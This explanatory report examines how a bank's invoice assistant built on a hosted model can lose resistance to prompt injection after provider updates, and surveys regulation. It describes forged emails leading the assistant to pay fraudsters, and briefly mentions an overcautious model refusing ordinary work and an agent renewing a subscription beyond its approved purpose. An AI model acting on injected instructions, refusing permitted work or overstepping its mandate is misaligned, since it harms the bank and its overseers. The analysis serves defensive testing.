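A bank could run one of the cheap tests every hour and use the results to decide when to run its larger regression tests. Chauvin and colleagues recommend this use for log-probability tracking. The bank should still run the larger tests on a fixed schedule, because a cheap test may miss a change that affects only some requests. The classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5, for example, affected only the requests it flagged, and the prompt "x" would be unlikely to trigger it.

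Rare faults are also easy to miss. Anthropic's routing error in August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If each request had the same independent chance of being misrouted, a check of 15 requests would have had an 11% chance of including at least one misrouted request. When the error peaked at 16% of requests, the chance would have been 93%. Even if a check had included a misrouted request, one odd answer might not have raised an alarm.

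A provider could give customers stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that can produce a signed record of the software and weights in use. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a small model's throughput by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once. The provider has to set up the system, and the customer has to trust the hardware manufacturer. The record would identify the model, but the bank would still have to test how well it resists forged emails.

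When a model's resistance to prompt injection comes from training, the provider operates one of the bank's security controls. The bank would test its payment limits if its engineers rewrote them. A model update can change this control just as much, and the bank knows less about what changed, so each update calls for a new injection test.

### Injection resistance from one version to the next

Newer versions don't always resist injections better. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that it was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several kinds of agentic work, including against prompt injection. The table compares attack success rates across versions, without added safeguards. The first five rows give rates for single attempts, and the last two give the chance of success within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test of indirect injections.

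| Test | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.5: 0.3% | Opus 4.6: 0% |
| Coding | Opus 4.6: 0% | Opus 4.8: 7.03% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8: 7.03% | Opus 5: 0.56% |
| Operating a computer | Opus 4.6: 17.8% | Opus 5: 0.54% |
| Web browsing | Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Opus 5: 3.70% |
| Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, 15 attempts | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |

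The Opus 4.6 figures and the coding and browsing figures for Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the Gray Swan comparison from Anthropic's system card.

The coding results rose sharply between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, then fell again. Better attacks may explain some of the rise, because the testers use adaptive tools that they can improve between releases. But Anthropic itself judged Opus 4.8 weaker than the previous version, so better attacks probably don't explain all of it.

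The evidence for improvement looks stronger for attacks on models operating a computer. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases against Opus 4.6, or 57.1% with safeguards. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. The later test of Opus 5 also had 14 scenarios, and attackers succeeded in one. If the scenarios were comparable, a fall from 11 to 1 is far too large to be chance.

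As with Claude Mythos 5, the results for Opus 4.6 varied widely between environments. Attackers never succeeded against it in coding, even after 200 attempts, but they succeeded in most of the computer scenarios.

OpenAI's results are also mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of its generation, did about as well as GPT-5.5, but two other variants did worse. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A customer that moved from GPT-5.5 to the newer Luna would have roughly doubled this measure of risk. VentureBeat also reports that OpenAI's score for resisting injections through connectors, which link a model to outside services, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for a later model. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

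An update that makes a model safer overall can still weaken some of its defences. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most of its alignment measures but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefilling, in which someone else writes the beginning of the model's answer. The susceptibility to harmful system prompts could matter to a deployer whose software copies stored memories into the system prompt.

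Nearly all these figures come from the companies that sell the models. Gray Swan is an outside firm, but Anthropic published the results that favour its own models over its competitors'. The disclosure about Opus 4.8 is more credible than most because it was against Anthropic's interest.

Safeguards can also keep some customers from noticing that a model itself has become less resistant to attacks. They cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding and from 31.5% to 0.5% in browsing. People who used Anthropic's own browser product might have noticed little difference from the previous version, but a bank without equivalent safeguards would have faced the higher rates.

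### How to test the assistant after an update

The bank should run its own forged emails against both versions of the model while the old one is still available. Detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 independent trials per version, and detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% takes about 11,700. A doubling of the remaining risk therefore becomes harder to measure as models improve, although the loss from each successful fraud stays the same.

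The choice of emails can also bias the result. If the bank keeps only the 20 forged emails that fooled the old version, the new version will almost certainly look better, because the test includes only the old version's failures. When output is random, even the old version would probably resist some of those emails on a second run. The bank should therefore run both versions on all the emails from the original test, including those that didn't fool the old version.

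It also needs new attacks written for the new version. Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can stop old attacks and still fail against attacks adapted to it. A fair comparison gives the attacker the same time and number of attempts against each version. If the bank spent a month refining attacks on the old model and an afternoon on the new one, the new one could look safer only because it was tested less.

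The test should also record the payments the model attempts, since the bank's payment software may block them. If that software refuses every account not on file, a test that counted only completed frauds would find none for either version, even if the new model tried to pay the fraudster five times as often. The bank can also log refused payments in normal use. A sudden rise after an update could mean that the model has become easier to fool, or that it makes more ordinary mistakes.

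### Where the outer defences still depend on the model

Moving a check into ordinary software makes it less dependent on the model, but some of the check's inputs may still come from one.

| Part of the defence | What a model supplies | What could go wrong after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for each request, as in Progent | The list of permitted calls | The rules permit a payment that the clerk didn't request |
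| A plan fixed in advance, as in CaMeL | The program that carries out the request | The program takes the account number from the email instead of the bank's register |
| Values taken from outside text | An invoice number, or a yes-or-no answer | The model returns the wrong value, through an injection or a simple mistake |
| Screening of emails or actions | A judgement about each one | More attacks get through, or more honest work stops |
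| Summaries of long sessions | A record of what the clerk wanted | A supplier's text appears to be her request |
| Reports to the clerk | The reason to approve or change something | She updates an account on file because of a forged email |

The models that do these jobs need their own tests. For a model that writes rules, the bank could collect a few hundred requests from clerks, write the correct permissions by hand and count how often the model's rules allow more than those permissions. Counting only completed attacks would be less informative, because the agent might resist an injection that the rules would have let through.

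For extracted values, the test should include honest emails as well as forged ones. Checking the invoice number against the ledger would catch a number that matches none of the supplier's open invoices, but would miss a mix-up between two of them. In that case, the money would still go to the right company for a real debt. The bank can tolerate more extraction errors when a fixed check limits the damage.

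An update can also weaken a defence indirectly. If the new model writes rules that are too strict, the payments will be safe, but the assistant will keep refusing ordinary work. Someone may then loosen the fixed rules to get the invoices paid. Regression tests should therefore measure how many legitimate tasks the assistant completes with every defence switched on.

Some controls, such as the bank's register of supplier accounts and a daily payment limit, don't use the model's output. A model update can't alter them, but the bank needs to retest them when its own engineers change them.

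## What do US bank regulators expect of banks that rely on a model provider?

A US bank that retests its invoice assistant after a model update may have to explain those tests to an examiner. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise state-chartered banks together with state regulators. Examiners read a bank's records, question its staff and can tell it to correct any problems they find.

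Four documents describe how US bank regulators think about suppliers and models. None has the force of law, and only the newest deals directly with AI agents.

| Document | Subject | Does it cover the invoice assistant? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party guidance, June 2023 | Relationships with suppliers of every kind | Yes, because the bank buys the model as a service | In effect |
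| Model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Models that produce quantitative estimates | No, because it excludes generative and agentic AI | In effect |
| Proposed third-party guidance, September 2026 | The same relationships as the 2023 guidance | It would | Open for comment until 16 December |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Banks' use of AI, mainly generative and agentic | Yes, if the OCC supervises the bank | Available to OCC examiners |

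### How much force the guidance has

The OCC states in its bulletin on the April model-risk guidance that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. A departure from the September proposal would not by itself justify action against a bank, even if an examiner considered the bank's approach poor practice, according to an article on Mondaq (2026). Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the November framework either.

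The laws behind the guidance still bind the bank. A payment that breaches a consumer-protection law does so whether a clerk or a model made the mistake. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes a rule of 27 August from the two agencies that defines an "unsafe or unsound practice" and raises the standard for issuing "matters requiring attention", the formal notices that tell a bank to fix a problem. An examiner who thought the invoice assistant too easy to fool would have to justify a formal criticism under that rule or another law, and could not rely only on a mismatch with the guidance.

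Examiners still draw on guidance when they advise banks. At two industry meetings in November 2026, the FDIC examiner Anna Banks reminded bankers of the agencies' existing third-party guidance. She recommended that they test a supplier's product by simulating what a customer would see, according to Jones Walker's *Compliance Update* (2026).

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the 2011 model-risk guidance, SR 11-7, carried the full weight of a supervisory expectation, whatever the agencies called it. This is an inference from a conclusion by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. It reads too much into that conclusion, since the act determines whether an agency must submit a document to Congress, not whether a bank must obey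 it. The article's prediction that examiners will keep asking about areas the new guidance leaves out is more convincing.

### Vendor models and the gap left for generative AI

The April 2026 guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It has a section on vendor models, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the guidance's approach to validating them as more streamlined than before.

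*Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* explains that a bank buying a credit-scoring model may have an outside party validate it and should document any changes it makes to suit its own borrowers. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation if it adds other controls to compensate.

Much of this would make sense for the invoice assistant, which the bank has customised with its own system prompt and tools. But the agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they are new and changing quickly. The American Bankers Association still welcomed the guidance, and its president, Rob Nichols, called the updates "necessary, practical and actionable" in the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The American Banker article agreed that SR 11-7 suited language models poorly, because it was written for conventional statistical models, but objected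 that the agencies had removed the old framework for these systems without replacing it.

The OCC partly filled that gap in November with a supervisory framework for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some model-risk principles may still be useful for generative AI under the framework. A bank may base how often it validates a system, and how independent the validators are, on the consequences of failure and how quickly the system changes. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) identifies the OCC as the first federal bank regulator with a framework specifically for AI. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors gave state examiners an AI-specific framework in September.

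### What the September proposal would change

On 11 September 2026, the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed a replacement for the 2023 third-party guidance. The proposal's four components are identifying risks, overseeing them in proportion to their significance, deciding which remaining risks to accept, and governance. The table draws on Mondaq and on Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

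| Matter | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that need most attention | Those that support "critical activities" | Those whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or materially harm the bank's finances |
| Inventory of suppliers | Covers every relationship | May leave out suppliers that pose little risk |
| Contract terms | Lists matters for the bank to consider | Sets no generally expected terms, even for higher-risk suppliers |
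| Supplier with a short history | Banks read the guidance as discouraging such suppliers | Staff experience, public sources and feedback from other customers may help to make up for it |
| Bank's own risk assessment | No explicit deference to it | Examiners give due consideration to the bank's reasonable judgement |

The proposed definition of a higher-risk supplier depends on what would happen if the relationship were disrupted. It doesn't fit the invoice assistant well, because a successful injection does damage while the service is running normally. If the provider suspended the model for three weeks, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, clerks could pay the bills by hand, and the bank might reasonably conclude that the provider was a lower-risk supplier.

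If a bank classifies a supplier as lower-risk, the proposal contemplates less detailed due diligence, standard contracts and less frequent monitoring. But a model provider's standard contract may allow it to change the model without notice. The agencies want banks to consider the size and likelihood of potential harm more generally, so a bank classifying a model provider should consider more than outages, and could count fraud through a working model as a reason for closer oversight.

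Morrison Foerster stresses that banks would remain liable, as now, for regulated banking activities that suppliers perform for them.

### How the OCC scales controls to consequences

The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026) introduced the framework for examiners. The title is the federal government's new term for AI, and the framework covers ordinary language models. The OCC groups the framework's 16 components under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

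The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, with less weight given to the agent's technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, had made a similar argument two years earlier. As ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports, he described AI first supplying information for human decisions, then working alongside people as a co-pilot, and finally acting for them as an agent. He said the danger from weak controls rose steeply at each step, so he wanted banks to set up controls and accountability before moving to the next one.

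The framework gives an example of how to sort uses of AI into four tiers. Steptoe lists seven factors, and the table applies them to the invoice assistant.

| Factor | The invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Consequences of its decisions | It can send money to a fraudster |
| Reversibility | The bank may recover a payment if it acts quickly, but it can't undo a disclosure |
| Customer or financial impact | The loss falls mainly on the bank, and its size depends on the payment limits |
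| Autonomy | High, unless a clerk approves each payment |
| Sensitivity of the data | It reads suppliers' prices and account details |
| Explainability | Logs show what it did, but not reliably why |
| Provenance | An outside provider supplies the model and can change it |

Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 of the OCC's framework as the lowest risk, with a person in control and no customer or financial data exposed. Tier 1 is the most critical and covers AI that has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. The OCC sets no scoring formula and no fixed list of controls for each tier, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The article names payment agents among the higher-consequence uses that may attract closer attention.

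An assistant that could pay any sum to any account without approval would belong in Tier 1. The bank could argue for one of the middle tiers if ordinary software allowed only payments that matched an open invoice, sent them only to the account on file, and capped the daily total. An assistant that only drafted replies for a clerk might still not qualify for Tier 4, because it would read financial data.

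If the payment checks put the assistant in a lower tier, a manager might later relax them because the tier is low, which would leave the assistant in the wrong tier. The bank could guard against this by recording which tier the assistant would be in without each control. That record would also show how much the classification depends on the model's own resistance to injection, which a provider's update could weaken.

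### Prompt injection and human oversight

The OCC includes prompt injection among the cybersecurity risks that examiners may consider. A separate National Law Review article lists others, including data and model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data or the model, and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model's abilities.

According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, the places where an attacker can try to cause harm. If the invoice assistant gains a tool for updating supplier records, its risk rises even though the model hasn't changed, because an attacker can use a forged email to target those records as well as a payment.

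The controls that the framework mentions for agents mostly work outside the model. They include giving an agent only the permissions it needs, limiting how fast it can act, and adding circuit breakers that stop it automatically when something looks wrong. A kill switch also lets staff stop it manually. These measures fit the evidence on adaptive attacks better than relying on the model to recognise every injection. They still need sensible settings, because a limit of 50 payments an hour would not prevent a single fraudulent payment.

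The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. Either person needs enough information, expertise, time and authority to stop the action, and a high volume of approvals may undermine the control. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports that concern. Merely naming a clerk as the reviewer would give a bank weak evidence that she could catch a forged invoice.

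### Testing, updates and vendors

Average results can hide the most serious failures. If the invoice assistant handled 10,000 honest emails correctly and paid two forged ones, it would still be right more than 99.9% of the time. Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring under the framework may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The bank could use the assistant's log of refused payments to monitor for those rare events.

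The framework mentions adversarial tests and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. It also mentions using one language model to judge another's output. This could help the bank check thousands of replies to suppliers, though the judging model would need its own tests.

Steptoe explains that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or if model updates, prompts or a third party's modifications change its behaviour. The framework also suggests that a bank may review a system's documented purpose and risk classification after a material change, meaning one large enough to require a review of the earlier approval. A new model supplied under the same name should count as a material change for the invoice assistant if the bank relies on the model to resist forged emails. The same update might justify a smaller review if fixed software controls every payment.

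The bank may need to revisit its privacy assessment when the model, provider, data or purpose changes, not only after an update. A use approved for internal research may need another review before it affects customers or decisions.

For outside models, the vendor-risk component covers the provider's access to data, changes to the model or service, notice of incidents, responsibility for errors, and concentration (heavy dependence on a few suppliers).

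The bank may have no contract with the company whose model it uses. Suppose it bought invoice software from a vendor that sends the emails to a hosted model. The model company would be a fourth party. The bank might learn of a model update only if the vendor told it, and it would have to go through the vendor to find out why the software had changed. The National Law Review's article on supervisory priorities notes that the bank remains accountable if such a nested system fails.

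### What an examiner might ask about the invoice assistant

The framework's components suggest questions like the following. They are illustrations, since the OCC leaves examiners to judge what matters at each bank.

| Component | Possible question | Evidence the bank could show |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Which payments may the assistant start, and when must it ask a person? | Written limits, and tests that try to break them |
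| Risk classification | Why did you choose this tier, and what would make you change it? | An assessment with and without the payment controls |
| Human oversight | How many payments does each clerk approve, and can she spot a forgery? | Approval records, and exercises with planted forgeries |
| Cybersecurity | What is the most that a forged email could achieve? | Tool permissions, payment limits and results of attempted attacks |
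| Vendor risk | How would you learn that the provider had changed the model? | Provider notices and the bank's own change tests |
| Testing | Have you repeated the injection tests on the current model? | Attack success rates for the old and new versions |
| Monitoring | Which rare failures would raise an alarm, and how soon? | Alert thresholds and logs of refused payments |
| Resilience | How would you stop the assistant and keep paying suppliers? | A rehearsed manual process or a tested second model |
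| Audit records | Can you reconstruct a disputed payment? | The email, model version, tool calls and approvals |

The question about permitted use may be harder than it looks. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC suggests writing an agent's boundaries in testable terms. A bank could replace "helps with accounts payable," which is too vague to test, with "may pay an open invoice to the account on file, up to the daily limit." An examiner may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result appears reasonable. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent tried to renew a lapsing subscription, which would be a control failure even if the price were fair.

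### Whether flexible guidance helps banks or weakens them

The agencies based their case for the September proposal on how banks and examiners used the 2023 guidance. According to Mondaq, the agencies concluded that its detailed examples had become checklists, and that its frequent use of "should" hid the need to adapt oversight to each supplier. Banks also read the guidance as discouraging arrangements with newer suppliers and as implying "an impossible goal of risk elimination". A bank that followed a long checklist for every supplier could put as much effort into overseeing its office security firm as into overseeing the company whose model starts its payments.

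Banks and technology companies had already pressed for change. In May 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026) criticized inconsistent application of the interagency guidance but acknowledged that banks and suppliers rely on it to offer modern services. Community banks and financial technology firms supported the report through their own trade groups. ICBA's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026) adds that generative AI and cloud providers took part in the roundtable behind the report. These providers know how burdensome repeated reviews can be, but they also benefit when customers ask them fewer questions.

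In 2023, Federal Reserve governor Michelle Bowman refused to support the guidance on third-party risk management, according to regreport.info's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023). She noted that the Federal Reserve's previous guidance had come with implementation aids and tools. A small bank may need more practical help even if it would also benefit from fewer expectations. The Federal Reserve has now proposed a separate guide for community banks, which may meet some of that need.

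Flexibility may reduce banks' leverage over powerful suppliers. Currently, a bank that wants notice of significant model changes can tell a provider that the agencies list such notice among the matters to negotiate. If the final guidance sets no generally expected terms, the provider can answer that regulators don't expect the clause. This objection is inferred from the two texts, and no bank or trade group is yet known to have raised it in a comment on the proposal.

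On the day they published the proposal, the three banking agencies also issued a joint statement on core service providers, the few companies that run the main account systems of many community banks. According to Campbell (2026), *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, the agencies complained that these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. The statement concerns core providers, but a small bank could face the same difficulty with a large AI company.

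Banks may still lose only a little leverage. The 2023 guidance never obliged a provider to accept any term, and it already allowed for banks with little bargaining power. The OCC framework could also restore some of their leverage. Mayer Brown expects that banks may measure AI providers' contracts against what they need to show examiners. A bank could then ask for notice of changes because it has to explain its testing, without claiming that a regulator requires the clause. This would help more if the Federal Reserve and the FDIC adopted similar frameworks, because a provider would find it harder to dismiss the request as specific to one group of banks.

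In 2024, Hsu observed that companies using AI bore most of the responsibility for its failures. He suggested a more ambitious approach based on the shared responsibility model of cloud computing, in which duties depend on the level of service the customer buys. For the invoice assistant, the provider might be responsible for the model's tested resistance to injection, and the bank for its payment controls. Neither the September proposal nor the OCC framework relieves the bank of responsibility in this way.

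On 24 November 2026, three trade groups, ICBA and two financial technology associations, launched the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council (T-PASC). A supplier would undergo one assessment that many banks could use, according to the National Law Review's *T-PASC Launches to Develop Common Standards for Bank Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). The FDIC and state supervisors support the initiative and will send observers, but they will not direct its standards or certify suppliers, according to the National Law Review's *FDIC and State Banking Regulators Announce Support for T-PASC Initiative* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and each bank must still judge its own relationship with the supplier.

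A shared assessment could give small banks information that a large model provider would not prepare for each of them. It couldn't show how well one bank's invoice assistant resists forged emails, because that also depends on the bank's prompts, tools and payment controls. The council plans to reassess a supplier after a material change in the supplier's business or operations, and it will have to decide whether a new model version counts as a material change.

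## How do other countries and sectors regulate reliance on a changing model?

Financial regulators outside the United States also hold the bank responsible for a model that the provider can change. They differ on what the provider must disclose and when the bank must review the model again. If a bank has branches in Paris, London, Toronto and Singapore, the same invoice assistant might have to meet several sets of rules.

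### Contracts, registers and exit plans under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires financial firms to manage the risk that their technology, or a supplier's, will fail. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company supplying cloud computing, software or data analytics counts as a provider of information and communications technology (ICT). That would include a company that sells access to a hosted model. A financial firm that uses such a provider is still fully responsible for meeting its own legal duties.

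DORA requires every ICT contract to describe the service and its expected performance, state where the provider will handle data, and include termination rights with notice periods. Some services support a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, continuity or legal compliance. Contracts for those services must also include measurable performance targets, audit rights and a transition period on exit. They must also require the provider to tell the bank about any development that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels.

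Whether that last term covers a model update depends on what the service levels measure. If they measure only uptime and response time, the provider would not have to mention an update that doubled the success rate of forged emails. If they included the model's score on an agreed set of forged emails, the provider would have to warn the bank about an update likely to lower that score. DORA doesn't require the term if the bank decides that paying for office chairs is not a critical or important function.

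The bank must also keep a register of all its ICT contracts and mark those that support critical or important functions. The register helps regulators see which suppliers many banks share. It records contracts and suppliers, so it would not change if a supplier replaced a model but kept its name.

For critical or important functions, the bank needs a documented and tested exit plan that covers both a decline in the quality of the service and the supplier's collapse. It could use this plan to leave a provider whose newer models are easier to fool. DORA also requires most firms to assess the risks after each major change to their systems or supporting processes, but firms must judge for themselves whether a supplier's model update is major.

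### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to inform the companies that build these models into their own products. Since August 2025, a provider that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to those companies. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

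The Act uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI system, whoever built it. A bank that builds an invoice assistant for its own use would normally count as the provider of that system, and so be entitled to the model's documentation. If the bank bought finished invoice software, the software company would receive the documentation instead.

The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for the builder to meet its own duties under the Act. It also covers things such as permitted uses, input formats and training data. The Act's list of required contents does not include resistance to prompt injection. A new safety filter or a routing fault could also change the service without changing anything the documentation describes.

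The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to update their documentation for new versions of a model and to keep earlier editions for ten years after the model's release. They also agree to answer a builder's request for necessary further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Act's duties still apply to both.

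Neither the Act nor the code requires notice before a change. A provider could replace the model and update the documentation on the same day. If the bank then asked about injection resistance and waited 14 days for a reply, an assistant that handled 1,000 supplier emails a day would have read 14,000 before the reply arrived.

### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

A single bank has little influence over a large cloud company, so the EU and the UK also oversee some suppliers directly. The three European financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical ICT providers on 18 November 2025. To compile it, they started with data from banks' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). DORA's criteria include how much financial firms rely on a provider for critical functions and how easily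 they could replace it.

EU regulators have designated 19 companies as critical ICT third-party providers under DORA, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). The list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". In July 2026 the Treasury designated the first four, which are companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (FCA, 2026) gives 13 July as the start of joint oversight by the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). All four are cloud companies, and three also develop their own AI models, but none has model development as its main business.

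In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the government to designate AI and cloud providers that are critical to finance. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the first designations but thought the government might later need to add specific AI firms.

Verdict reports that designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to regulators. The regulators' rules also require them to assess, test and approve changes to their systemic services before making them. Regulators rarely place a duty to manage change on the supplier. However, the oversight covers only systemic services to the financial sector, and banks remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with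 new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026).

A London bank that used Claude through Amazon would gain only partial protection. If Amazon's model-hosting service counted as systemic, the rules could cover changes to the software that runs Claude there. Anthropic, which trains the weights, would remain outside the regime. Both the EU and UK regimes also focus mainly on whether services keep running securely, so they may not catch a model that has become easier to fool but still answers every request on time.

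### Model-risk rules in the UK and Canada

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It sets expectations for these firms but imposes no duties on vendors. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it can cover a system that produces text. The April 2026 US model-risk guidance, by contrast, excludes generative AI.

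The PRA expects a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated as strictly as the bank's own models. The bank should also validate its own use of the model and compare the model's performance with actual outcomes. The more important a model is, the more closely the bank should monitor it and the more often it should revalidate it. SS1/23 does not require vendors to announce changes, so a bank relying on a hosted model has to arrange to be notified or detect changes through its own tests.

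*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), deals with vendor updates more explicitly. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated banks and insurers. Until then, an older version applies only to deposit-taking institutions, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy, model risk management*. The new guideline covers AI methods that process input data to generate results, a definition broad enough to include the invoice assistant.

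OSFI lists events that should prompt a review, including a breach of performance limits, a significant change in data, and a change to the model's algorithms, parameters or supporting components. It also tells institutions to monitor outside dependencies, giving version updates as an example. New weights behind an alias would clearly change the model's parameters, and new serving software might count as a change to a supporting component.

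In the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23*, OSFI declined institutions' request for a grace period to validate vendor updates after they go live. It wants institutions to approve a model change before they implement it, though they may adopt an exceptions policy that allows limited, specific uses before validation is complete.

When a model's weights change, a bank could meet this expectation with a pinned version but not with an alias. The exceptions policy might help if the old version were retired before staff finished testing the new one. The bank could, for example, let the assistant prepare payments for a clerk to make until testing was done.

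OSFI also made no exception for vendors that refuse to share documentation, even though Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) warns that many AI vendors may not yet have the governance, validation and reporting that banks will need. For products with secret methods or data, OSFI wants banks to have controls that check whether the answers are appropriate. A bank can check this by testing the product with emails it has forged itself, but it can't fill in missing documentation that way.

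Two other expectations require more control than a bank has over a hosted model. OSFI wants the bank's inventory to record the version of each model that carries more than negligible risk, but an alias may not reveal the version. It also wants institutions to keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback, but only the provider can keep a hosted model running. The bank can still keep its test results and the model's old answers.

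OSFI's approach to rating risk suits the invoice assistant better. The rating that determines how closely the bank reviews a model is based on the model's inherent risk, before controls reduce it. Payment limits would therefore not lower the assistant's rating or be a reason to review it less often, and a manager could not use a low rating that depended on the limits to justify loosening them.

### Singapore's guidelines and the MindForge handbook

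The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions, but none of their expectations takes effect before October 2027. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*, the expectations on third-party AI are in the second phase, which institutions must meet by 7 October 2028.

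Financial institutions in Singapore remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them. They should get adequate assurance from the supplier that the AI suits its intended use and add their own controls where that assurance falls short. If they still can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, they should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The required controls include monitoring and change management. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents, so its expectations for the invoice assistant may become more specific.

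The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm. Its examples include drafting emails and summarising internal meetings. Basic policies might be enough for an assistant that only drafted replies to suppliers, but not for one that could start large payments.

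Project MindForge, which MAS led, produced a handbook with more practical advice. The 24 participants included banks, insurers and technology companies. According to Fintech News Singapore, the handbook warns that a supplier's update can add AI to a product that had none, or change AI that the institution already uses. The handbook includes an "AI Card", a template on which a supplier describes its model's intended use, limitations, training data and monitoring.

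Suppliers often refuse to disclose some of this information. The handbook suggests three partial substitutes: an indemnity (the supplier's promise to cover certain losses), an outside auditor's report, and the institution's own tests. For the invoice assistant, tests would be the most useful, because an indemnity pays only after a loss and an auditor's report on the supplier would not cover the bank's own prompts and tools.

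Fintech News Singapore also recommends contract terms that require notice of significant retraining. It claims, without offering evidence, that most vendors would accept them, but large model providers may be less willing than small software companies.

Some banks will use a model only through another vendor. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian securities firms, asked MAS to focus its third-party rules on AI that institutions buy directly. That would reduce the institutions' work, but the rules could then miss a hosted model that a vendor's invoice software relies on. In Canada, OSFI added no special rules for such fourth-party models, but it expects a review of a vendor's model to include any other models that feed into it.

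### NIST's voluntary actions on suppliers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024. It suggests actions for organisations in any sector and has no legal force of its own. The actions include checking suppliers before purchase, monitoring their systems in use, planning for incidents and preparing a fallback, which may be manual. NIST also suggests that contracts assign responsibility for changes in a system over time, such as those caused by fine-tuning, and that organisations ask suppliers to notify them of serious incidents.

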